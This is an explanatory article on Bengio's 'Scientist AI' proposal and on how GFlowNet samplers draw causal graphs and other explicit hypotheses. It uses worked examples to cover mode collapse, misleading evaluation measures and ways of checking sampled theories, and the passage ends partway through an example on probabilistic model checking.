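# Neural samplers over explicit hypotheses: does checking the sampled theories make a world model trustworthy?

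## What does it mean to combine a neural sampler with explicit hypotheses?

A neural sampler over explicit hypotheses is an AI system in which a neural network proposes explanations of some data and writes each one in a form that people and ordinary computer programs can read. Each explanation may be a causal graph (a diagram showing which things directly cause which others), a program, or a list of logical statements. The system draws many explanations, the more probable ones more often, and averages over them to predict what would follow from a given action. AI safety researchers are interested in the idea because a system that judges whether actions are dangerous would be easier to trust if people could read the theories behind its judgements.

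The best-known proposal of this kind is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and his colleagues. They want a "non-agentic" system, which explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. At its centre is a world model. The term is used loosely, and Quanta Magazine described it in September 2025 as a representation of the environment that an AI carries inside itself. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, any such representation is stored in numerical weights that nobody can simply read. Bengio's proposals define the world model more specifically as a probability distribution over explicit hypotheses.

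### Scores, posteriors and guardrails

A hypothesis, or theory, is a possible account of how the world produces the data. For example, if fish are dying in a lake, one theory is that hot weather has lowered the oxygen in the water, and another is that a factory has discharged a poison. The observations so far, denoted D, do not rule out either theory.

Bayesian probability has a standard way to weigh the two. Each theory h starts with a *prior* P(h), its probability before the data came in. Bengio and his colleagues give a theory that takes L bits to write down a prior proportional to 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves the prior. This is a formal version of Occam's razor. If the hot-weather theory takes 10 bits and the factory theory 12 (real theories would take far more), hot weather starts out four times as probable. Each theory also has a *likelihood* P(D | h), the probability of the observed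 data if the theory is true. Suppose it is 0.04 for hot weather and 0.08 for the factory, because more of the fish died near the factory's outflow pipe than heat alone would lead us to expect. A theory's *score* is its prior times its likelihood, so hot weather scores twice as high as the factory.

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores, the *normaliser* Z, gives the *posterior*, the probability of the theory after the data:

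P(h | D) = P(h) P(D | h) / Z, where Z = Σ P(h′) P(D | h′), summed over every hypothesis h′.

If hot weather and the factory are the only two theories, their posteriors are two thirds and one third.

In simple cases, a theory's score can be computed from that theory and the data alone, but dividing by Z makes its posterior depend on all the other theories as well. Suppose there is a third theory, a parasite, whose score equals the other two combined. The posteriors of the first two then fall by half, to one third and one sixth, although nothing about either theory has changed, and studying only those two would not have revealed this.

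To predict something, one averages over the theories, each weighted by its posterior:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(h | D) P(harm | a, h), for a proposed action a.

Suppose the town wants to reopen the lake to swimmers and has only the first two theories. If hot weather killed the fish, the chance that someone falls ill is 1%; if poison did, it is 30%. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 11%. A *guardrail* is a component that blocks an action or an answer when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it would keep the lake closed. A system that kept only the most probable theory would have reported a 1% risk and allowed swimming.

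In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) favor the Bayesian approach mainly because it averages over several theories. Ordinary training, they argue, makes a network overconfident because it doesn't push the network to keep several explanations when one fits the data well enough. Averaging helps only with the theories it includes.

### Why a network draws the theories

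The sum is easy to compute with two theories. But three variables already allow 25 causal graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18. If the theories are programs of unlimited length, there are infinitely many. Nobody can compute Z for ten-variable graphs or for such programs by going through the theories one at a time.

Scoring even a single theory can take a lot of computation, because a theory seldom covers everything that affects the data. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the general difficulty with wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is when it rains, but harder to say how probable rain is when the grass is wet, because one has to consider the other kinds of weather and whether somebody left a sprinkler on.

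One way to avoid computing the sum is to draw theories at random, with frequencies equal to their posterior probabilities. Out of 900 draws in the two-theory lake example, about 600 would be hot weather and 300 the factory, and the average of the 900 harm estimates would be close to 11%. The difficulty is getting the frequencies right without knowing Z. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a classical family of methods, starts from a candidate theory, makes small random changes to it, and keeps or rejects each change by comparing scores, which does not require Z. However, it can be very slow, and it may spend a long time on one group of similar theories before it reaches another good group that is very different.

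The alternative is to *amortise* the work, which means using a lot of computation once to train a network that can then answer quickly. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this with a scientist who practises solving problems through two decades of schooling and gradually becomes much faster at hard questions in her field. Without amortisation, she would skip school and work out every answer from scratch.

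A neural sampler is a network that outputs hypotheses one at a time, with frequencies that should match the posterior. Bengio's group mostly uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. As Bengio explains in *Generative Flow Networks*, these networks build a graph or other object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to its score.

*Coverage* is the extent to which a sampler draws each hypothesis of appreciable posterior probability in proportion to that probability. Good coverage is hard to achieve because nobody has a stock of examples drawn from the posterior over theories of the world, the way a network learning to write English has examples of English. The sampler has to learn instead from the scores of the theories it tries during training, and generalise from those to the rest.

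### How the proposal took shape

The idea began as a criticism of large language models. Bengio and Hu argued that reasoning requires a world model, which holds knowledge of how the world works, and an inference machine, which answers questions from that knowledge. They observed that a language model uses one network for both, although in their view the two jobs call for networks of different sizes. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. A world model should therefore be compact, since real data are limited and a big model can overfit them. The inference machine can be as big as the budget allows, because it can be trained on an unlimited supply of questions put to the world model.

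At this stage the world model did not have to be readable. Bengio and Hu allowed that it might itself be a neural network that rates how well an answer fits a question. In May 2023, Bengio's *AI Scientists* turned the separation into a safety proposal and tentatively introduced readability. One network, the "AI Scientist", would sample theories one at a time, in proportion to their posterior probability, without needing to list them all. A second network would learn from the first to answer questions. Bengio thought it might be possible to restrict the first network to a language people understand, including mathematics and code, so that its theories would come out in pieces resembling scientific papers.

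In February 2024, Bengio proposed in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that the hypotheses be written as computer programs or causal graphs, with the length-based prior described above and no limit on their size. To encourage readability, he suggested favouring hypotheses that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. People would then inspect what the network writes instead of deciphering its internal activity, which is much harder. Bengio conceded that some theories might not be fully translatable, in which case at least the concepts in them should be interpretable.

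The February 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues is the fullest description of the two-part design. They treat explicit statements as a defining property of the system. The world model outputs a posterior distribution over theories. Each sample describes part of a causal model, consisting of statements about the world and the causal links between them. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X.

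Many statements in a theory concern *latent variables*, which the data do not show directly but which would help explain the data. The poison in the lake is a latent variable if nobody has tested the water. The paper applies this idea to text. When a sentence appears in the training data, the system observes only that someone wrote it. It has to infer whether the sentence is true and what the writer intended, whereas a language model would learn to produce similar sentences.

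Bengio and colleagues expect such theories to be readable partly because scientific theories are written in language people understand and still predict a great deal. They expect the prior to help too, since it favours compact theories that split the world into many small mechanisms with few variables each. The analogy with science has some force, but a compact theory can still be hard to read, just as a very short program can be baffling. The paper also allows mechanisms that consist of a complicated numerical formula or, as a last resort, the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor. The evidence was also thin in early 2025. According to the paper, researchers had tried these sampling methods only on theories about particular domains, short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate.

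Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to answer intuitively much of the time, as a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water may still judge by eye where a stream will go, without being able to put the judgement into words. They still want users to be able to press the machine for more detailed explanations. In this design, the readable theories sit between two unreadable networks, one that generates them and one that turns them into probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later divides the work differently, between a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements and an Explainer that proposes which statements to consider.

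### Between the expert's model and the black box

Explicit models are also attractive for a wider programme called guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-wrote, argues that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees like those society expects of aircraft and nuclear plants. The scheme has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to. Even a flawless proof gives no protection if the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to be interpretable if possible, so that people can see its assumptions and judge whether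 it is correct. They also require it to cover all future effects that bear on safety, and to err on the side of including too much where feasible. Being able to read a model's parts helps people interpret it more than it helps ensure this coverage.

The simplest way to get a readable model is for experts to write it, as engineers do for aircraft controllers and scientists do for epidemic simulators. Dalrymple and colleagues think hand-written models are likely to give the best understanding of the underlying assumptions, but doubt that people can write adequate ones for the world economy, a sensitive ecosystem or the behaviour of human users. The opposite approach is to train an opaque predictor, a network that takes a description of an action and outputs a forecast. This scales to any subject with enough data, but it gives people no theory to inspect.

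A neural sampler over explicit hypotheses is a compromise between a black-box model and one written by experts. The network does the work that experts could not finish, and experts can still read its output. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. They put a black-box simulator at level 1, a learned generator of causal models at level 2, and causal models that human experts have fully audited at level 3. For level 2, they propose testing whether the generator gives enough credence to particular models that people have already made, such as those in the scientific literature. A sampler could pass this test and still overlook a theory that nobody has thought of.

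Bengio had seen this difficulty by 2024. He sorted a sampler's possible errors into wrong probabilities for the right theories, bad theories that it includes, and good theories that it misses. He expected further training to correct the wrong probabilities, and thought the bad theories would mostly make the system too cautious. He called the missed theories the "really serious danger" because they can leave the system confidently wrong about harm, and drawing more samples does not expose them, since the network hardly ever draws them.

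A year later Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to that of a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. Reasoning from the mountains already found helps, as does luck, but the person can't be sure of having found them all without standing on every spot. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, though they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee it will find better ones. People can read and check each theory the network samples as they would a colleague's, but nobody has verified the network's coverage of the possible theories. It is therefore an open question how much this checking justifies trust in the final estimate of harm.

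## How does a neural network learn to draw causal graphs in proportion to their probability?

Causal graphs are a convenient test for neural samplers because, with only a few variables, we can list every possible graph and compute the exact posterior for comparison. Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant has recorded each hour whether a valve was open (V) and whether the pressure spiked (S), and the two often coincide. A graph with no edge means that the coincidence is due to chance. V→S means that opening the valve causes pressure spikes, while S→V means that the spikes push open a relief valve. Opening the valve is dangerous only if V→S is correct. A graph with both arrows is excluded because the samplers described below draw only *directed acyclic graphs* (DAGs), in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

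Suppose that, after scaling, "no edge" has a score of 1 and V→S and S→V each have a score of 4. The last two tie because a record of two things happening together does not show which one causes the other. The scores sum to 9, which is the normaliser Z, so a correct sampler outputs "no edge" with probability 1/9 and each of the other graphs with probability 4/9.

### Building a graph one edge at a time

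Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a GFlowNet called DAG-GFlowNet to draw DAGs. It starts with all the variables and no edges. At each step it either adds one edge or stops and outputs the graph. A *mask* rules out edges that are already there and those that would close a cycle. To prevent cycles, the program keeps a table of which variables lead to which others, and forbids an edge from X to Y if Y already leads to X. With d variables, updating the table after each new edge takes on the order of d² operations, which is much less computation than searching the whole graph for cycles every time.

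In the valve example, the sampler starts with three options: stop, add V→S, or add S→V. Once it has added either edge, the other would close a cycle, so it has to stop. It therefore only needs to learn to choose among the three options with probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9.

With more variables there are too many partial graphs to store a separate set of probabilities for each, so a neural network computes them. DAG-GFlowNet uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, in a variant that needs less computation. Its input is a list of all d² conceivable edges, each marked as present or absent, and its output is the probability of stopping and the probability of adding each permitted edge. The network uses the same weights for every partial graph, so training on some graphs also changes the probabilities for graphs the sampler has never built. This can help the sampler find good graphs,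 but it can also make those probabilities less accurate.

The "flow" in the name comes from a comparison with water in pipes, which *Trajectory balance* (Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) uses to explain the method. Nine units of water enter at the empty graph. One drains out there, four flow to V→S and four flow to S→V. Each pipe's share of the water is the probability of that choice.

Larger graphs complicate this because the sampler can reach them by several routes. If the plant also has an alarm (A), the sampler can build the graph V→S→A by adding either V→S or S→A first. A graph with k edges has k! such routes, and the probability of drawing it is the sum of their probabilities. The graph's score therefore has to be divided among its routes. A *backward policy*, written P_B, does this by assigning a probability to each order in which the finished graph's edges could be removed.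 The simplest policy removes edges uniformly at random, which gives every route an equal share, 1/k! of the score.

### The loss and what it guarantees

A *loss* is a number that training tries to reduce. Whitammer and colleagues introduced one that has become standard for GFlowNets, the *trajectory balance* loss. A trajectory τ is a complete route from the empty graph to a finished graph G, and its loss is

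L(τ) = [ log ( Z_θ · P_F(τ) / ( R(G) · P_B(τ | G) ) ) ]²

Here P_F(τ) is the product of the probabilities of all the choices along the route, including the final choice to stop, and R(G) is the graph's score. Z_θ is a single number that estimates the normaliser. It is learned along with the network's weights, so training never requires adding up the scores of all the graphs. The loss is zero when the flow down the route, Z_θ · P_F(τ), equals the route's share of the graph's score. Each training step draws a route, computes its loss, and adjusts the weights and Z_θ slightly to reduce it.

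Whitammer and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero on every complete trajectory, the sampler draws each graph with probability exactly proportional to its score R(G). Zero loss means that Z_θ · P_F(τ) = R(G) · P_B(τ | G). Summing both sides over all the routes to one graph G gives Z_θ · P(G) = R(G), where P(G) is the probability that the sampler outputs G, because the backward probabilities sum to 1. Summing this over all graphs shows that Z_θ equals the true normaliser Z, because the P(G) also sum to 1. Therefore P(G) = R(G)/Z, which is the posterior.

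DAG-GFlowNet uses a different condition, *detailed balance*, which compares neighbouring graphs. If G′ is G with one more edge, then

R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′)

For the empty graph and V→S, the left side is 4 × 1 × 1/9 and the right side is 1 × 4/9 × 1, so the condition holds. The condition doesn't need Z_θ because the sampler may stop at any DAG, and the probability of stopping takes its place. The loss is again the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. It depends on the two graphs' scores only through their ratio, which saves a lot of computation. An extra arrow into S changes only the part of the score that concerns S, so the program doesn't have to recompute the rest. Deleu and colleagues show that if the condition holds for every pair of neighbouring graphs, the sampler again draws from the posterior.

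Both guarantees require a condition to hold for every route or step. The training loss averages only over those that come up in training, and there are far too many to cover them all. The theorems deal with this by assuming that the procedure for picking training routes gives each one some chance of being picked, however small, and that the average loss reaches its lowest possible value. A real training run is finite and stops when the measured loss looks low.

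### A sampler that never draws V→S

A sampler can go badly wrong in the valve example without any sign of it in the loss. Suppose it happens to favour S→V early in training and stops adding the edge V→S. Training on the other two graphs can then converge as follows.

| Graph | Score | Correct sampler (Z_θ = 9) | Collapsed sampler (Z_θ = 5) | Loss of the collapsed sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | 1 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 0 |
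| S→V | 4 | 4/9 | 4/5 | 0 |
| V→S | 4 | 4/9 | 0 | infinite, but never measured |

The flow is 5 × 1/5 = 1 for "no edge" and 5 × 4/5 = 4 for S→V, and both match the graphs' scores. The loss is therefore zero on every trajectory the sampler visits, and the learned normaliser is 5, the sum of the scores of the graphs it still draws. Without knowing that Z should be 9, nobody could tell from these numbers that a graph with almost half the posterior was missing. Detailed balance has the same problem, because it too fails only on the step to V→S, which the sampler never takes.

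A network of this kind never gives a permitted edge a probability of exactly zero, because its last layer (a *softmax*) always outputs positive numbers. But this helps little when the probability is very small. If the probability of V→S is one in a million, the loss on that trajectory is large, about 185, but the trajectory comes up only once in a million draws, so it adds about 0.0002 to the average loss. In 100,000 draws, the chance that it never comes up is roughly 90%.

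With two variables, a little random exploration would fix the problem. If the sampler chooses one step in twenty at random, it tries V→S about once in 60 draws, and the large loss then pushes the weights back towards the correct answer. But on larger problems, a good graph may be several unlikely edges away from any graph the sampler usually builds. If reaching it takes three choices in a row, each with a 1 in 100 chance, the sampler gets there about once in a million draws.

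### Early results

There are 29,281 DAGs on five variables, few enough for a computer to score them all easily. There are about 3 × 10^22 on eleven variables and about 2 × 10^72 on twenty. Deleu and colleagues treat five variables as the practical limit for comparing a sampler with the full posterior.

For the five-variable test, they generated 20 random networks, took 100 data points from each, and computed the exact posterior. They then used the sampler's draws to estimate the probability that one variable directly caused another, that a chain of arrows led from one to the other, and that one belonged to the other's *Markov blanket* (the variables that, once known, make all the rest irrelevant to predicting that variable). The estimates correlated strongly with the exact values.

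This is good evidence for small graphs, although such summaries can be accurate even when the sampled graphs are wrong. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between a graph with two particular edges and a graph with neither. A sampler that always drew just one of the two edges, each half the time, would get the probability of each edge right without ever drawing either graph. The estimates for chains and blankets would catch some of these errors.

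For twenty variables, Deleu and colleagues compared the sampled graphs with the graph that had generated the data. Over 25 datasets, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with the alternatives, including two Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. With fifty variables it was still competitive but less consistent. They suggest this was partly because the network did not fit the detailed-balance condition closely enough. These tests are weaker evidence about coverage than the five-variable test, because a hundred data points leave many twenty-variable graphs plausible, and a sampler could miss many of them and still draw graphs fairly close to the true one.

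The test on real data used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells. The reference was a graph with 17 edges that biologists had proposed, which Deleu and colleagues warn may be neither realistic nor complete. The methods were judged partly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true edge gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541, and the other six methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. Its graphs needed 22.9 edge changes on average to match the reference. A graph with no edges would have needed 17, fewer than the average for any method. Perhaps there were too few data or the reference was wrong, but either way we can learn little from this experiment about which samplers are good.

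Deleu and colleagues also looked at how varied the graphs drawn from these data were. They grouped graphs that observation alone cannot tell apart, such as V→S and S→V. DAG-GFlowNet drew from many groups, and often drew several graphs from the same group. By contrast, 1,000 draws from BCD Nets, a competing neural method, contained only two different graphs. However, even with only eleven variables, DAG-GFlowNet missed a group that scored higher than any it drew, which MC³, the older of the two Markov chain methods, found.

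A further experiment, on 5,400 protein measurements, allows a partial comparison with an exact answer. Some of the measurements came from cells that scientists had disturbed with chemicals. Other researchers had already computed exact edge probabilities for such data by dynamic programming, which avoids listing the graphs but gives no distribution over whole graphs. The exact probabilities had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.700 for the neural sampler, DAG-GFlowNet, and 0.665 for the classical one, MC³. DAG-GFlowNet's edge probabilities therefore seem to have been quite far from the exact ones.

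Deleu and colleagues found that training became harder as the dataset grew. More data make the posterior more sharply peaked, so adding one edge can multiply or divide the score by an enormous factor, and the network has to reproduce these jumps. If the priors in the valve example are equal, each arrow is 4 times as probable as "no edge". With ten times as much data of the same kind, each would be roughly 4^10, or a million, times as probable. This makes such a sampler harder to use as a world model, which would have to learn from far more data than a few thousand cell measurements.

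### Drawing the graph and its parameters together

DAG-GFlowNet outputs only the arrows. Predicting how likely a spike is when the valve is open also requires *parameters*, which measure how strongly each variable depends on its causes. DAG-GFlowNet's score averages over all possible parameters, and a formula for that average exists only for simple models, such as those in which every effect is linear.

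Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, removed this restriction with a sampler called JSP-GFN. It builds a graph edge by edge as before, but when it stops adding edges it also draws a value for each parameter. Each hypothesis is then a graph together with its parameters. Scoring it doesn't require averaging over parameter values, so each dependence can be a small neural network. Training can also estimate the score from a small random batch of the data at each step, which makes larger datasets practical.

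On five variables, again with 20 datasets of 100 points each, the edge probabilities from JSP-GFN had a root-mean-square error of 0.018 and a correlation of 0.998 with the exact ones. BCD Nets had the next lowest error, 0.215. Two Markov chain methods had errors of 0.357 and almost no correlation with the exact values. The comparison covered only linear models, because the exact answer is infeasible to compute for the others, but it is still the strongest result in favour of these samplers.

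For twenty variables, Deleu and colleagues needed a test that did not require the exact posterior. A hypothesis's log-posterior is its log-score minus log Z, so if the sampler is accurate, plotting its log-probability for each hypothesis against the log-score should give a line with slope 1. They plotted 1,000 draws from JSP-GFN, found a slope close to 1, and concluded that the sampler was accurate "*at least* around the modes it captures". A *mode* is a group of probable hypotheses separated from other such groups by improbable ones.

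The plot includes only hypotheses that the sampler drew, so the collapsed valve sampler would pass this test perfectly. Its two graphs have scores of 1 and 4 and probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5, so they lie on a line with slope exactly 1. The line is shifted down by log 5 instead of log 9, but only someone who already knew Z would notice the error.

With 4,200 protein measurements, the slope was no longer close to 1, and JSP-GFN gave its own hypotheses too little probability. The draws also clustered on a few graphs, which Deleu and colleagues attributed to the larger dataset concentrating the posterior itself. When they reduced the data to 100 measurements, the slope moved closer to 1. Their explanation is plausible, but the plot would look much the same if the sampler had missed some of the probable graphs. JSP-GFN was slightly worse than the better Markov chain method at predicting held-out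 measurements on these proteins, and clearly better on a dataset of 61 genes.

They mention two more limitations. First, JSP-GFN draws the parameters from a bell curve, which has one peak, although the true posterior for a neural-network model can have many. Some of the extra peaks are harmless because they come from renumbering the network's internal units, which doesn't change its predictions, but others may not be harmless. Second, the edges show statistical dependence, so reading them as causes requires experimental interventions or further assumptions.

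### How training loses modes

Later research has focused more on failures. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing one, in which a sampler quickly settles on the modes that are easy to reach and then rarely visits the others. Because the training signal from a mode is proportional to how often the sampler visits it, the rarely visited modes get even less correction. In one demonstration, a single GFlowNet covers only the mode nearest to its starting point.

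A larger or better-designed network would not necessarily fix this. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives an example without a neural network. The sampler moves along a chain of states, where it can only stop or continue to the next one, and the far end has a high score. Each state has its own adjustable probability of stopping, so the correct answer is easy to represent. Even so, a sampler trained on its own draws fails to converge in a reasonable number of training steps. This is unsurprising, because a sampler that starts out equally likely to stop or continue reaches the end of a twenty-step chain about once in a million tries.

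DAG-GFlowNet takes the usual precaution of making some training steps at random, which in theory gives every route a chance of being tried. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (*Avoid What You Know*, 2026) point out that once the sampler has nearly collapsed onto some of the modes, the random steps may also have a negligible chance of reaching the others. When they trained a GFlowNet with random steps on a distribution shaped like two rings, it concentrated most of its probability on one high-scoring region and neglected the more distant one.

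According to *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026), if a sampler reaches a mode with probability ε, the expected number of draws needed to find it is proportional to 1/ε, which grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way. Before the sampler finds the mode, the measured loss can look as if training has finished. The paper also notes that samplers trained from different random starting points can end up on the same modes because they all learn from the same scores. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence of good coverage than it may seem.

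*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the expected loss to the mismatch between the sampler's distribution and the target, and analyses how quickly training converges. But the expected loss includes routes that almost never come up, and the collapsed valve sampler shows how far the measured average loss can differ from the loss on those routes.

### Wrong distributions with good marks

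da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, study errors that can arise even when the sampler has found everything. They start from a perfectly balanced network and add some extra flow, δ, to one step. The damage is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the correct probabilities and the actual ones. It comes to at most

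δ / (Z + δ) × (1 − the smallest posterior among the hypotheses beyond that step).

If one extra unit of water runs down the pipe to V→S, the probabilities become 1/10 for no edge, 5/10 for V→S and 4/10 for S→V. The distance is then 1/18, exactly the bound. The collapsed sampler's distance is 4/9, the whole posterior probability of the graph it lost. On branching problems, the same excess can cause more error near the start than near the end, because more hypotheses lie beyond it. The ordinary detailed-balance loss still gives all steps equal weight. When da Silva and colleagues gave the early steps less weight, based on the number of hypotheses beyond them, training converged faster on two of four benchmark problems and about as fast on the other two.

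Da Silva and colleagues also found distributions that some samplers cannot represent however long they train. Many GFlowNets use a *graph neural network*, which describes each point in a graph by its pattern of connections. In a very symmetrical graph, every point gets the same description, so the network has to give the same probability to adding an edge in one place as in another, even if the two resulting graphs have different scores. They built graphs with eight points and three connections at each, where one extra edge should have had probability 0.1 and another 0.9. The standard network gave each 0.5 throughout training. A modified version, which also receives the graph that each edge would produce, learned the right probabilities. DAG-GFlowNet probably avoids this failure, since its variables carry labels that distinguish them for the network.

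Da Silva and colleagues' most worrying finding for anyone who relies on published results is that the measures researchers use can rate a faulty sampler above a correct one. Researchers commonly count the high-scoring objects that a sampler has found, or report the average score of the best of them. Another measure, "accuracy", divides the average score of the sampler's draws by the average that the correct distribution would give, and caps the result at 100%. Da Silva and colleagues tested two GFlowNet variants in a form that they had proved could learn the wrong distribution. Both got 100% accuracy on every task they were tried on, and they found more high-scoring objects than a sampler trained with ordinary trajectory balance. That sampler did learn the right distribution, but its accuracy was between 81% and 97%.

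In the valve example, a correct sampler's draws have an average score of 33/9, or about 3.67. The collapsed sampler averages 3.4, so its accuracy is 93%, even though it never draws a graph that has 4/9 of the posterior. A sampler that drew S→V every time would average 4 and count as fully accurate. These measures suit someone searching for a good drug molecule, for whom any high-scoring candidate will do, but a world model also needs to draw graphs in the right proportions. Da Silva and colleagues propose a better measure, which compares the sampler's probabilities with the scores on small random sets of hypotheses.

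### Attempts to recover the lost modes

Most of the proposed remedies use a second sampler to search for hypotheses that the first one misses. Dall'Antonia and colleagues multiply the main sampler's probability for each hypothesis by the sampler's learned normaliser. If the product is lower than the hypothesis's actual score, the hypothesis is under-represented. They train an exploring GFlowNet to draw only under-represented hypotheses, favouring those with high scores, and the main sampler then learns from the explorer's draws as well as its own. For the collapsed valve sampler, the products are 1 for "no edge", 4 for S→V and 0 for V→S, so a perfect explorer would draw V→S every time. On tasks such as designing peptides (short chains of amino acids) and bit strings, this method often found high-scoring objects much faster than earlier methods.

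*Boosted GFlowNets* trains samplers one after another, each concentrating on what the earlier ones covered poorly. *Mixture of GFlowNets* trains a group of samplers that exchange data, and tries to make them miss different modes, so that a mode is lost only if all of them miss it. da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, divide the space of hypotheses into parts, train a sampler on each, and combine them using one more sampler that sets how much probability each part gets. They report better coverage than with a single sampler. They also show that a GFlowNet generalises less well from the hypotheses it has seen as the space grows, which is discouraging for a sampler meant to draw theories of the whole world.

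These methods make lost modes less common, but an explorer can only pass on modes it has found. Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that their explorer draws under-represented hypotheses in the right proportions if its loss is zero on every trajectory. In practice, they measure that loss only on trajectories the explorer draws, with some random steps mixed in. As with the original sampler, these measurements can't establish that the loss is zero on every trajectory, as the guarantee requires.

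The best hope for finding modes that no sampler has visited is for the network to infer them from modes already found. Whitammer and colleagues tested this on grids of 4,096 points, with high scores near the corners and wide stretches of low scores in between. Their GFlowNets converged to nearly the right distribution, even when the scores in between were very low. But the peaks on these grids form a regular pattern, so finding some of them helps a network find the rest. It is much less clear that the theories a sampler has already found would help it find a theory unlike any of them.

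## What can be established by inspecting a single sampled hypothesis?

Even if a sampler misses some theories, it writes out the ones it draws, so people can examine those without trusting the sampler. What they can learn from a theory depends on whether it is a causal graph, a program or a list of logical statements.

### Causal graphs

The arrows missing from a graph are predictions about the data. Suppose the sampler draws V→S→A for the chemical plant, so that opening the valve causes pressure spikes and spikes set off the alarm. There is no arrow from V to A, so the valve can affect the alarm only through the pressure. Among the hours with a spike, the alarm should therefore go off equally often whether the valve was open or closed, and the same should hold among the hours without one. This is a *conditional independence*, and the *d-separation* rule gives all the conditional independences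 that a graph implies. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015) describes a program that lists the testable ones, which involve only measured variables. Graphs with fewer arrows generally imply more conditional independences, so they are easier to refute.

These predictions are hard to test because two alarm rates will always differ a little by chance, and no general-purpose statistical test keeps its false-positive rate at the intended level for every kind of data. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) examined three real systems that already had an accepted or well-motivated graph. With the tests set to a 5% false-positive rate, the graph for proteins in immune cells failed 8% of its tests, a graph of connected cloud services failed 22%, and a graph of what determines cars' fuel consumption failed 50%. Some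 of these failures may be due to unreliable tests or unmeasured common causes, and others to mistakes in the graphs.

To decide how many failures are too many, Eulig and colleagues shuffle the names of the variables. A shuffled graph has the same shape and makes the same number of predictions, but about the wrong variables. If the original graph fails far fewer tests than most of the shuffled ones, it is significantly better than random. All three graphs passed. This is a weak requirement, but on the protein data, graphs from two of the three causal discovery algorithms they tried did not meet it. They describe a graph that passes as "corroborated (but not verified)". They also warn that if an algorithm has already used an independence to choose a graph, finding that independence in the data again is no further evidence for the graph. The same caution applies to a neural sampler, which learns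 from scores computed on the data.

V→S and S→V imply no independences, so no test for independence can refute either. But they predict different results if somebody opens the valve. To work out what a graph predicts, one removes any arrows into V, sets V to "open", and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the engineer has a record of ten hours, with a spike in four of the five hours when the valve was open and in one of the five when it was closed. If every possible spike rate was equally likely beforehand, V→S gives a 71% chance of a spike in an hour when she opens the valve and 29% when she closes it. S→V gives 50% either way. She can therefore see from the graphs that setting the valve herself and recording the spikes would help her decide between them.

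The same record is enough to compare the graphs' scores. Under the same assumption about spike rates, the probability of a particular sequence with k spikes and m hours without one is

k! m! / (k + m + 1)!

With no edge, the ten hours form a single sequence with five spikes, which has probability 1/2,772. With V→S, the open and closed hours have separate spike rates. Each group has probability 1/30, so together they have probability 1/900. The valve's own record contributes the same factor to both graphs, so it cancels. If the priors are equal, V→S therefore scores about 3.1 times as high as no edge (2,772/900). S→V ties with V→S because the record has the same pattern when the two variables are exchanged. Deleu and colleagues used formulas of this general type to score graphs when training DAG-GFlowNet. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation.

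### Programs

If a theory is a program, the most direct check is to run it on data that the sampler did not see in training and compute the probability it gives to what happened. Other checks need no data. A *type checker* can confirm before the program runs that it never adds a temperature to a pressure. An *invariant* is a property that should hold at every step, such as the amount of liquid in a tank never being negative. Programmers can prove it by showing that it holds at the start and that no step breaks it. A program with the wrong boiling point for a chemical could still pass both of these data-free checks.

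Running a program is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. If the program gives a disaster a one-in-a-million chance per run, a million simulated runs have about a 37% chance of containing none. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability instead. The user writes the property to check in a formal language called temporal logic, and an algorithm checks it against a model of a system that behaves partly at random (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*).

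Suppose a sampled theory describes a batch of chemicals as follows.

| Current state | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Normal | 90%: the batch finishes safely; 10%: the pressure spikes |
| Spike | 70%: the pressure returns to normal; 20%: the plant shuts down safely; 10%: the vessel ruptures |

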